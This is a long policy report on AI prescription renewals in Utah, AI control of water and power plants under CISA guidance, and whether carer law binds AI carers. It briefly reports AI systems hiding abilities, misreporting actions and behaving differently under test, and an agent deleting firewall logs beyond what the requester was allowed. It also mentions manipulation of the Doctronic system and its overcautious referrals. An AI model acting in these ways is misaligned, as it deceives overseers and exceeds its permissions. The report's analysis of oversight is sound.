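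In May the state published results for the first five months. Some press accounts said the AI system agreed with doctors 91% of the time, and others said 97%. Both figures come from the state's data sheet, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference.

The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a recent laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. The 97% figure counts every recommendation that either doctor accepted. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor instead of recommending renewal. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctors considered 69% of these referrals correct and the rest overcautious.

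For every 100 requests, that comes to roughly:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 66 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor accepted the renewal | 4 |
| Neither doctor accepted the renewal | 2 |
| System passed the case to a doctor, who thought this right | 19 |
| System passed the case to a doctor, who thought this overcautious | 9 |

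The 91% figure is the better measure of agreement, because second doctors saw only the cases where the first had doubts, so their opinions could only raise the score. If they had also reviewed the other cases, they would probably have questioned some renewals that the first doctors had accepted. The State of Utah told the medical board in a set of slides, *Healthcare AI*, that doctors agreed with the system as often as with one another, but second opinions on disputed cases alone can't establish that.

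The reviewing doctors also worked with Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to tell the system about a fainting spell, the doctor wouldn't know about it. The state has since begun an independent review.

These results are better evidence about the first phase than about the last. Suppose the system eventually approves 1,000 renewals a month on its own, at the same level of agreement. Neither doctor would have accepted about 30 of them without more information, and a 10% sample would catch about three of those. Most of the 30 might be harmless. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. But rare harms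 are hard to detect in a small group. Even if none of the first 250 patients were harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3/250, or 1.2%.

Outside testers also found that people who tried to manipulate the system might succeed. The AI office replied that its safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely, and that firm blocks prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs.

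The benefits are even less certain. The AI office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed contributes to 125,000 American deaths a year. That figure includes people who forget their pills, can't afford them or dislike the side effects, and quicker renewals won't help most of them. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including its cost. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

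### The licensing board's protest

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only once the service was running. On 20 April 2026, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still checking every renewal. They also said the board's role was advisory, and complained that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The board addressed that complaint in May, when the members present voted unanimously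 in public to ratify the letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

The board overstated its case about ordinary practice. As the AI office points out, doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals with little review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking a doctor. But the state's main answer holds only for the first phase. The pilot is meant to find out whether doctors can stop checking every renewal, and the board was objecting to that goal. The AI office also conceded in its May memo that missing records matter most for people with chronic illnesses, who are the patients the pilot serves. It decided to encourage, but not require, patients to share their full medical records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

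Those patients stand to gain the most from the service and would also depend on it the most. If Doctronic refuses a renewal, someone with a family doctor can call that doctor instead. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raises a related worry. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks, so a patient who can renew online in minutes may lose touch with the doctor who would have noticed a new problem.

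It was also unclear who was responsible for mistakes. In its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims over renewals.

National bodies mostly sided with the board. The American College of Physicians wrote in June that it opposed letting an AI system approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. Representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards told the Utah board that their guidance treats AI as a tool for clinicians and doesn't cover autonomous use, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June. Doctors have a financial interest in remaining the only people who can prescribe. Utah's officials aren't neutral either, since they announced the pilot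 as a "groundbreaking partnership" before they had any results.

The AI office and the board have since set up a joint working group, and the office has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots. The office is also considering licensing AI systems somewhat as states license doctors, with FDA-evaluated training followed by a supervised "digital residency". BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026) counted four states that had passed laws allowing such healthcare trials by June and seven more with bills pending.

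Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. The agreement was due to expire in October 2026 unless the state extended it, which it could do once, for up to a year. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once it has shown that the system is safe. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a system after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Patients and pharmacists would find it much harder to notice a change to the software that decides on renewals than a new drug on the list.

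## What may AI systems do in power, water and other infrastructure?

Patients in Utah who distrust Doctronic can ask for a doctor, but a household that distrusts its water company can't get piped water from another. Whoever runs a town's water or electricity therefore has power over everyone who lives there. They could cut off the whole town, or use remotely controlled meters to cut off a single home. They could also let the water become unsafe, and residents might not notice for days. People can store some water or buy a generator, but few could manage that way for long, least of all someone on a ventilator at home.

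### Forecasting demand and operating valves

Utilities use AI mostly for predictions and office work. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes companies that use it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to repair first. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings of $20 million from better choices about which power plants to run, and up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasts.

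A forecast affects the public only through somebody's decision. If an AI system underestimates tomorrow evening's demand, the utility has hours to notice the error and may have to buy expensive power at the last minute. An AI system that operates a valve or a breaker (a switch that disconnects part of the grid) changes the supply directly, and the first sign of a mistake may be a dry tap. The difference between forecasting and direct control shrinks if staff always do what the forecast implies.

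Some projects are moving towards direct control. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes an AI system that adjusts inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Researchers tested it on commercial inverters in a laboratory, where a simulator produced sudden voltage swings, before trying it in the field.

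### What the AI controls at Hwaseong

South Korea's state water company, K-water, has gone much further. At its Hwaseong treatment plant, which can process 260,000 cubic metres of water a day, AI runs every stage of treatment. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, a company presentation, lists what it sets:

- how far the inlet valves open;
- the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together;
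- the speed of the paddles that stir the water;
- the dose of chlorine;
- the dose of ozone;
- when machines clear away sludge;
- when each filter runs.

It also chooses which pumps to use. To set the coagulant dose, the system measures the incoming water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity, and assigns the water to one of ten types, such as water after heavy rain or water full of algae. A model predicts the right dose, the plant applies it, and the system recalculates it every one to five minutes as new readings arrive. Operators relying on laboratory tests took more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change. The models are fairly simple, and K-water trained them on one to three years of its own records. It has since extended the technology to 43 plants.

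These settings give the system considerable power over the public. Too little chlorine lets germs through, too much is poisonous, and closed inlet valves would eventually empty the taps. In its notes on the plant, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in setting the chemical rates as minimal and reports a staff of 25, working in teams of four.

### The December 2025 guidance

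Six weeks after Shin's presentation, nine security agencies from seven countries published advice on systems of this kind. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the work of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical processes. The agencies set out four principles for its owners:

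1. Understand AI and its risks, and train staff to check what it tells them.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job, since an established tool may do it as well.
3. Decide who is responsible for the system, and test it away from live equipment first.
4. Build in human oversight and fail-safes.

Most of this would be sensible advice in any industry. The measures that matter most to the public deal with how the AI system is connected to the machinery.

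The agencies prefer to keep the AI system outside the control network. The plant sends out its sensor readings, ideally over a link that carries data in only one direction, and the AI system analyses them elsewhere. It might warn staff that a generator will fail within a month, but it cannot send commands to the generator.

Hwaseong couldn't work this way, because a system that sets the chlorine dose has to send commands in. For such cases, the agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop. They suggest adding points where a person must step in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold. They say more firmly that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

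If the AI system fails, or its performance drops below a set level, the plant should revert to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI system. This is harder for a public service than for a factory, which can usually stop the machine. Stopping a water plant would prevent a chlorine overdose but leave the town without water, so somebody has to be able to keep the plant running without the AI system.

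### The May 2026 guidance

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced a second document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote with agencies from four other countries. It covers AI agents on ordinary computer networks and refers readers to the December text for industrial controls. It still matters to utilities, because an agent in the office might order chemicals or handle customers' accounts.

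The agencies want each agent to have the least access its task requires, and to receive credentials for important actions only when it needs them. In one of their examples of what can go wrong otherwise, a company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install updates. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the employee's do not.

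A person should approve any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. The organisation, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. It should also classify actions by how easily it could reverse them, and keep the means to restore an earlier state. In physical systems, though, reversing the action may not reverse the harm. An engineer can close a breaker again in seconds, but that won't help a patient whose ventilator stopped, and correcting a fault in water treatment won't help people who have already drunk the water.

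The agencies add that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would keep agents out of most decisions that affect a utility's customers. Yet the agencies open the same document by noting that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities".

### Who the measures stop

An intruder, a faulty model and an operator who wants control over the public could all do similar damage, but the recommended measures work very differently against each.

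| Measure | Intruder | Faulty model | Controlling operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data out one way | Strong: taking over the AI gives no route to the valves | Strong, though staff may still act on bad advice | No protection |
| Minimal privileges | Limit what a hijacked agent can do | Limit the damage | No protection, since the operator grants the privileges |
| Human approval | Helps if the approver notices | Helps if the approver notices in time | Helps only if employees refuse |
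| Safety limits and manual fallback | Help unless the intruder can disable them too | Stop extreme settings but may miss small errors | Little protection, since the operator can change the limits |
| Reversibility | Speeds up recovery | Speeds up recovery | No protection, since the operator decides whether to reverse |
| Logs | Help investigators | Help engineers find the fault | Help only if an outsider can read them |

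One-way data is the best of these measures against a model that goes wrong, because it works whether the model has drifted out of date or is deliberately deceiving its owners. In the May guidance, the agencies warn that some AI systems have hidden their abilities or misreported their actions, and that agents may behave differently when someone is testing them.

The agencies cover intruders and faulty models at length, and the May text also covers dishonest employees. Neither document covers an organisation that turns its own system against the public. This omission is understandable, since security agencies write for the owners of infrastructure, but some of their advice would help an owner who did this. For example, they recommend contracts that let the operator, rather than the vendor, switch AI features on and off. This protects a city from a careless supplier, but it would also help a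 mayor who wanted to punish a rebellious district.

Automation may also remove an informal check. A manager who wanted to do something outrageous with a large, manually run waterworks would need many employees to cooperate, and some might refuse or talk to a journalist. At an automated plant with four people on a team, the manager would have far fewer to persuade.

### Approval at machine speed

Whether a person can approve an AI system's decisions depends first on how quickly they must be made. *Thinking fast and slow*, a 2026 paper on power systems, puts grid protection, which disconnects faulty equipment, at milliseconds and the shifting of electric car charging at hours. Nobody could approve a decision within milliseconds, and engineers have long left grid protection to automatic devices. Those devices follow fixed rules, which are much easier to test in advance than a model that learned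 from data.

Hwaseong lies in between. If the system recalculates all seven settings every one to five minutes, it makes about 2,000 to 10,000 decisions a day. At the faster rate, an operator would have less than nine seconds to approve each one. Most of those decisions presumably change very little, so the operator would soon start approving them without checking.

Research on other kinds of work suggests that human operators may not catch an AI system's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people using automated systems in aviation and monitoring tasks overlooked problems that the system failed to flag, and followed its advice when it was wrong. The size of the effect varied with the task, the interface and how accountable people were, so better design should help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every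 decision as the strongest form of control, but one that becomes rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows. It describes such approval as impossible for an agent that acts over a long task.

The usual alternative is for staff to watch the system and step in when something looks wrong. They need a way to tell a bad action from one that is unusual but correct. After a violent storm, the right coagulant dose at a water treatment plant may look as strange as a wrong one.

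A plant can test whether its staff properly check an AI system's proposals before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. Testers can also insert plausible but wrong proposals and block the actions before they do any damage. The method comes from finance, but a waterworks could use it by proposing a wrong chlorine dose. If the staff approve the dose, the plant is running with less human control than its managers think.

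### Running the plant by hand

Falling back to manual control works only if someone still knows how to run the system by hand. The agencies warn in the December guidance that staff who rely on AI may lose those skills, but offer no measurements. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses.

There is little direct evidence on whether infrastructure operators lose their skills when they rely on AI. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that skills may fade this way, but it covered only a few months, and a water plant may use AI for decades.

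The published accounts of Hwaseong give some reason for concern. Blue Dot Network, which certifies infrastructure projects, praises the system in *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant* because it "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". If so, operators will get the least practice in the conditions where manual control is hardest. K-water also attributes nearly half of its $6.8 million in yearly savings to cheaper inspections, as sensors take over from people walking around the plant. Shin and Blue Dot report costs, efficiency and response times, but not how well the staff run the plant with the AI switched off.

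None of this shows that K-water should go back to manual dosing, which was slower and open to human error. It could instead switch off the AI on an ordinary day and time how long staff take to assume control of dosing. For such handovers, *Agent Reliability Profiles* suggests recording how soon someone responds, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the system does in the meantime.

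### What is binding

Both guidance documents are advisory. The December text states that all actions taken under it are voluntary, so a utility could ignore every recommendation in it without violating the guidance. Existing safety and cybersecurity law still applies, and the EU's AI Act will add duties for some infrastructure systems.

On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator launched an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric companies (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Companies must report twice a year on how they use AI and what kind of model they use, with the first reports due within 60 days (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). The rule doesn't limit what the AI may control, but it gives people outside the companies a list of systems to ask about. The companies may struggle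 to answer, since one expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why.

A rule can restrain the operator directly without mentioning AI. Since 1 June 2026, New York utilities have been barred from cutting off a household's electricity for non-payment during extreme heat, as the power company Orange and Rockland has told its customers. The ban applies whether a clerk or an AI system would have ordered the disconnection.

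## What limits bind human carers, and do they reach AI carers?

New York's ban on summer disconnections protects the household itself, which biosecurity rules seldom do. People in care need their carers close by, so keeping carers at a distance can't protect them. Lawmakers, with human carers in mind, have had to limit what carers may do to the people they look after. They presume that people can decide for themselves, put guardians under court supervision, restrict the use of drugs and locks as restraints, and demand loyalty from anyone who manages another person's affairs.

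### A presumption that people can decide

The main law in England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, starts by requiring everyone to assume that a person can make their own decisions unless someone establishes otherwise. Before treating a person as unable to decide, a carer must take "all practicable steps" to help them, such as explaining the choice in simpler words or waiting until they are more alert. Making an unwise decision doesn't by itself prove that a person lacks capacity.

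The test applies to one decision at a time. A person fails it if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. A man with dementia might fail the test for selling his house but pass it for choosing his lunch.

If he fails, a carer must act in his best interests and consider less restrictive ways of doing so. People often call this the "least restrictive option" rule, but the carer need only have "regard" to a less restrictive method, and only if it would work "as effectively". A care home could consider hiring a night attendant, decide against it and keep locking the front door, provided it could still show that the lock was in the resident's best interests.

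Restraint has to meet a stricter test. Under section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person restrained, not just convenient for staff, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. The Act's official notes give the examples of pulling someone away from a road and sedating someone to treat them. Restricting a person's movement counts as restraint even if they don't resist.

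Many people admire these principles, but a House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2014 found that professionals often didn't know or follow them. It blamed paternalism among doctors and fear of risk in social care.

### When contentment counts as consent

A locked door may also deprive the resident of liberty. If it does, European human rights law entitles them to a proper legal procedure and access to a court. In the Cheshire West case of 2014, the UK Supreme Court held that people who lack the mental capacity to decide where to live are deprived of liberty if they are under "continuous supervision and control" and "not free to leave", even if they seem happy.

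The test brought independent checks to many more people than the system could handle. Applications to authorise confinement in England rose from about 14,000 a year to more than 300,000, and councils missed the legal deadline for most of them.

On 2 June 2026, seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled that decision in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). Courts must now look at the whole situation, including the purpose of the restrictions, how normal the setting is and whether the person objects. Someone who lacks the capacity to choose where to live may still give "valid consent" to confinement if they are aware enough of their circumstances to know and communicate whether they are happy with them. The ruling affects about 400,000 people in England and Wales, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court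 decision* (2026).

There is a good case for the change, because the old test disregarded people's feelings even when they could express them well, and it treated a family home much like a locked ward. But three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Their worry is understandable, because a resident who appears content may now lose the independent check that would have shown whether they really were.

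The judges recognised part of this problem. In a passage quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, they named sedatives, restraint devices and electronic monitoring as measures that carers could overuse or abuse. They also held that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. But the carers who report that a resident is happy often also control her medicine and who she sees, so they can influence how happy she looks.

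### Guardians, courts and loyalty

In the United States, a state court can appoint a guardian for an adult who can't manage alone. The guardian may be a relative, a professional or an agency, and the adult typically loses the right to sign contracts, marry or make medical decisions. Under the standards in AARP's *Adult Guardianship*, the guardian should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the person would have, and turn to an objective view of the person's best interests only if substituted judgment is impossible. Most states require guardians to report on the person's welfare and money, but each court chooses how often.

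Guardians who handle money also owe a duty of loyalty, which an English court applied very strictly in *Keech v Sandford* in 1726. A trustee held the lease of a market on behalf of a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have had them otherwise. Judges can't easily tell an honest trustee from one who didn't try hard to renew for the child, so they forbid the profit in both cases. A model American law from 2017 gives people who manage an incapacitated adult's property "duties of prudence and loyalty".

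These duties haven't stopped guardians from stealing. For GAO's *Guardianships* (2010), investigators examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people, or about $34,000 each. In 12 of the cases the courts had failed to oversee the guardian after the appointment, and in six they had appointed people with criminal convictions or serious money problems. The investigators also applied for certification as guardians in four states, using one invented identity with bad credit and another with a dead person's Social Security number. They succeeded everywhere. (They had picked states that didn't require fingerprint checks or lengthy training, so other states may do better.)

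An unproven allegation that GAO collected shows how a guardian can use medical care to harm someone. A Florida man became his 93-year-old grandmother's temporary guardian by claiming that she had terminal cancer. He moved her to a hospice, where she died 12 days later from the effects of morphine. She actually had ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. He was also accused of stealing $250,000 from her estate.

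Nobody knows how common such abuse is. GAO couldn't determine its extent, and when it returned to the subject in 2016 it still described the extent as "unknown", as Gurnon reports in *If Your Parent Has a Guardian, Be On Guard*. The National Center on Elder Abuse cites an estimate of 1.3 million open adult guardianships in 2016, but most states lack even a basic count. Courts oversee at least $50 billion in assets under these arrangements, according to Business Insider.

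Pennsylvania has tried to improve supervision with software that alerts a court when one of its guardians turns up in another legal case. The software has flagged hundreds of guardians, although some of those cases may be only landlord disputes. Kornicki (2026), in *The Truth About Training*, complains that the state responded in December with a training programme instead of finding out what the guardians had done. Kornicki is a campaigner, but the complaint is reasonable because the alerts can't protect anyone unless someone investigates them.

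### Sedation for the staff's convenience

eCFR's *Freedom from abuse, neglect, and exploitation* bars American nursing homes from restraining residents with drugs "for purposes of discipline or convenience". If a medical symptom justifies restraint, the home must use the least restrictive alternative for the shortest time and keep reassessing the need. This requirement is firmer than the English duty to consider other methods.

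The most concerning drugs are antipsychotics, which treat conditions such as schizophrenia and can also make people sleepy. The FDA has not approved them for dementia and warns that they raise the risk of death in older people who have it. The American Psychiatric Association accepts them for dementia only when symptoms are severe, dangerous or very distressing and other methods have failed.

The health department's inspector general reviewed inspections of 40 nursing homes for *Nursing Homes' Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (HHS OIG, 2026). One home gave an antipsychotic to a woman over 100 years old because she carried baby dolls and talked happily about them. Another gave one to a woman who shouted at night when staff took a long time to answer her call light. A third resident disliked the shower spray and was much calmer when staff poured water from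 a cup, but the home left the cup out of her care plan and kept her on the drug. A director of nursing said medication was "fastest and easiest".

Each of these homes was supposed to have several safeguards. A pharmacist must review each resident's drugs monthly, a medical director oversees the doctors, and staff must try to reduce the dose. In Vermont, after a doctor reduced an 87-year-old man's dose, nurses gave him twice the ordered amount for a month. The inspector general chose the 40 inspections deliberately, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are. In June 2026 the office announced a nationwide count (HHS OIG's *Nationwide Analysis of Antipsychotic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2026)).

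The officially reported share of long-stay nursing home residents receiving antipsychotics fell from 23.9% in late 2011 to 14.2% in mid-2025, according to *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. But the measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, and it affects a home's public star rating. The HHS inspector general's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* describes homes that falsely diagnosed residents with schizophrenia to hide their use of the drugs.

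CMS now checks the homes' own reports against insurance claims, which raised the reported national rate of antipsychotic use from 14.64% to 16.98%, according to its *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025). The corrected rate is still well below the 2011 rate, which had the same flaws, so much of the fall is probably real. But residents may be no less sedated. In 2022 the inspector general found that about 80% of long-stay residents had received a psychiatric or mood-altering drug in each year from 2011 to 2019, and that anticonvulsants became more common as antipsychotics declined. Homes may have responded to a limit on one class of drugs by using another.

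Staff do sometimes have a real problem to solve. *Drugs Are Widely Used To Sedate Dementia Patients* (Rau, 2026) describes Marjorie Tingley, an 85-year-old woman with dementia in Michigan. Her care home's logs recorded that she hit, kicked or elbowed aides on at least ten days in a month, mostly while they were washing or dressing her. The home asked her sons for permission to sedate her. They resisted, and the family is now suing over alleged emotional abuse and wrongful eviction. Aides shouldn't have to put up with being kicked, but many of the non-drug methods that worked in the inspected homes took more staff time, and one psychiatrist told inspectors that a resident "would do fine without the medication" if there were enough staff.

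### Deciding for people or helping them decide

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, calls into question the premise of all these safeguards, that one adult may sometimes decide for another. It recognises that disabled people have "legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life", and requires governments to provide the support they need to use it.

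In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted this to mean that countries must abolish substitute decision-making, including guardianship and decisions based on "best interests". They should replace it with supported decision-making, in which a person keeps their legal rights and gets help from people they trust. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the decision should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences.

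Supporters of this view argue that tests of mental capacity are imposed almost entirely on disabled people, while everyone else may make terrible decisions without a hearing. Guardianship also deprives people of practice at deciding, which can make them look less capable later. Nonprofit Quarterly notes that many people need help understanding information or considering options but can still make the decision. The best-known American example is Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down's syndrome. The National Council on Disability's *Beyond Guardianship* calls her the face of a new wave of reform. Her parents wanted her in a group home, but in 2013 she persuaded a court to let her live with friends who would help her make her own choices.

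Opponents of the committee's reading include psychiatrists and several governments. Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that it could deny treatment to people in a severe crisis, and so damage their rights to health and life. Canada and Australia declared when they joined the convention that they understood it to allow substitute decisions with safeguards. Opponents can point to Article 12, which requires that measures be proportionate, last for the shortest possible time and receive regular independent review. Such limits would be odd if the article allowed only support that the person could decline.

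The two sides are closer in practice than in principle. When a person is unconscious, somebody has to work out what they would have wanted, and a guardian using substituted judgment would ask much the same question as the committee's supporter. The hard cases arise when a person clearly wants something that will badly harm them. In those cases, abolishing guardianship would prevent some unjustified control but leave some people unprotected. It could also make abuse harder to see, because there is no court order to appeal against when a supporter quietly steers someone's choices.

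### What AI carers do

AI carers already have some of the same access as human ones. They fall roughly into four groups.

| AI carer | What it can observe | What it can withhold or control |
|---|---|---|
| Home monitor | Movement, sleep, falls, and sometimes sound or video | Whether anyone hears of a fall; doors, if connected |
| Care robot | The person's body and surroundings | Lifting, fetching, or help to stand |
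| Companion for an older person or child | Conversation, moods and daily routine | Company, reminders and sometimes calls to family |
| Therapy chatbot | Symptoms, secrets and suicidal thoughts | Advice, and referral to a human |

The evidence of benefit is uneven, and many of the better trials tested devices simpler than those now on sale. The British ATTILA trial gave people with dementia either a full package of sensors and alarms or a basic one. The full package didn't significantly delay their move into residential care, though families usually hope such equipment will.

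Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024) that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots kept more of their workers and used physical restraints less. This suggests that robots can reduce coercion if they give staff more time, though better-run homes may simply be more likely to buy robots.

An Australian trial of PARO, a robotic baby seal, divided 415 care home residents with dementia into three groups. One group received the seal, another the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the third usual care. The working seal gave residents somewhat more pleasure than usual care did, but had only a small advantage over the switched-off one. Some of the benefit evidently comes from having something soft to hold.

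New York's Office for the Aging reported that 95% of older people using ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion, felt less lonely. The figure is self-reported and has no comparison group. Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that a conversational program that asked questions during a story helped three- to six-year-olds understand it about as much as a human partner did. The study used short reading sessions, which are very different from a toy that talks to a child all day.

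The evidence for therapy chatbots is stronger. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot in a randomised trial of 210 adults. After four weeks, symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, much more than among people on a waiting list. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and the researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, which commercial services seldom promise to do.

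Any of these systems can also stop working for every family on the same day. Human carers can leave too, but they don't usually all leave at once. Embodied, an American company, sold a robot called Moxie as a companion for children at about $800. When the company ran out of money in December 2024, it warned parents that Moxie would stop working without its servers. Parents then had to explain this to children who had become attached to the robot.

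### Whom the old rules bind

None of the four devices binds an AI system itself, because the law doesn't treat it as a person who can owe a duty. They can limit AI carers only by binding the company that made the system or the organisation using it.

The presumption of capacity applies to whoever acts for the person. If a care home in England installs a door that locks automatically when a resident approaches it at night, the home or its staff must still meet the conditions for restraint. But those conditions require someone to reasonably believe that restraint is necessary and proportionate, and when the door locks, perhaps nobody has formed that belief about the resident. The staff made their judgement weeks earlier, when they chose the settings. The law would work better if the home had to review the settings for each resident and record every time the door stopped them.

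A monitor that watches someone all day comes close to "continuous supervision", but since Cheshire West was overruled, such supervision no longer determines whether a person is deprived of their liberty. If a resident seems content, the home may conclude that no safeguards apply. A companion designed to keep people cheerful could help make a resident seem content, even if nobody intended that effect.

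The courts supervise the guardian. An English court can appoint only an individual or, for property and money, a trust corporation to make decisions for someone, so an AI system is not eligible. However, a guardian might let an AI system pay the bills, choose the care home and draft the annual report to the court. The judge would then be supervising a guardian who had done little more than sign, and the company that made the system would have no duties to the court.

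The gap is even wider for supported decision-making. An AI system could explain a tenancy agreement patiently, in plain words, as often as someone wanted, which is the kind of help Article 12 calls for. It would also be very well placed to influence the person's decision, as experiments on persuasion suggest, and the person might have no way of noticing.

The American ban on restraint for convenience is the rule that applies most readily to AI carers, because it binds "the facility". A nursing home that sedates a resident on a program's advice is as responsible as one that does so on a nurse's. But the ban doesn't cover the program's maker or people living in their own homes. Other parts of the regulation work only for humans. A nursing home may not employ individuals with a finding of abuse against them in a state registry, but no such registry exists for AI models. Staff who suspect a crime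 must report it to the police within 24 hours, or within two hours if someone is seriously injured, but this duty doesn't extend to a camera that records the same event.

The care provider is therefore the main party that existing law can hold responsible. This is sensible if providers know what their systems do, but many may not. Scottish Care's *When Ai acts in our name*, a blog post from the body that represents Scotland's independent care providers, warns that care staff are already using AI tools informally and without recording it. It also raises the concern that local services are coming to depend on distant companies they can't control.

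### Loyalty and the language of care

The duty of loyalty is the hardest of the four to extend to AI carers. A guardian may not profit at the expense of the person they protect, but a companion app's owner earns more when a lonely user stays subscribed. The law generally treats that owner as a seller, even if the user confides in the app.

The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed making companies that hold sensitive personal data "information fiduciaries", with duties somewhat like a doctor's. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. They doubted that a vague second duty could overcome a business model built on keeping people's attention. Their objection is strong against a general duty but weaker against specific prohibitions, such as a ban on selling what a user says in confidence,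 which would be closer to the kind the court imposed in *Keech*.

Some companies have begun to describe their systems in terms of care. *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, by Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney (Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, July 2026), uses Anthropic's constitution as an example. In that document, published in January, Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to show genuine care for users' wellbeing and autonomy. The paper raises three objections to such language. It can amount to "care-washing", which makes a product seem ethical while it collects data or encourages dependence. It may lower people's expectations until simulated company seems good enough. And governments may spend less on human carers, most of them women, if they think machines can do the work.

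Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues accept that AI can help carers and the people they look after, but they assert that no technology can replicate care, which some philosophers would dispute. They don't show that any particular company's words are insincere. Their main point, though, doesn't depend on what AI systems feel. A court can remove a disloyal guardian, but a company that publishes its values can usually revise them whenever it likes. On Pettit's account of domination, even a sincerely kind company would have unchecked power over its users.

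They want minimum standards and independent oversight designed with carers, and are working on their own framework. *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, a shorter version by Emmer De Albuquerque Green for the university, adds that the Casey Commission is about to ask the public in England what adult social care is for, while technology companies are already supplying their own answer.

### State laws on AI therapy and companions

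American states have started to regulate the makers of AI carers directly. Illinois went furthest in August 2025, when it reserved therapy for licensed professionals. Therapists there may use AI for paperwork and some other support, but may not let it conduct therapy with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Violators face fines of up to $10,000. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care.

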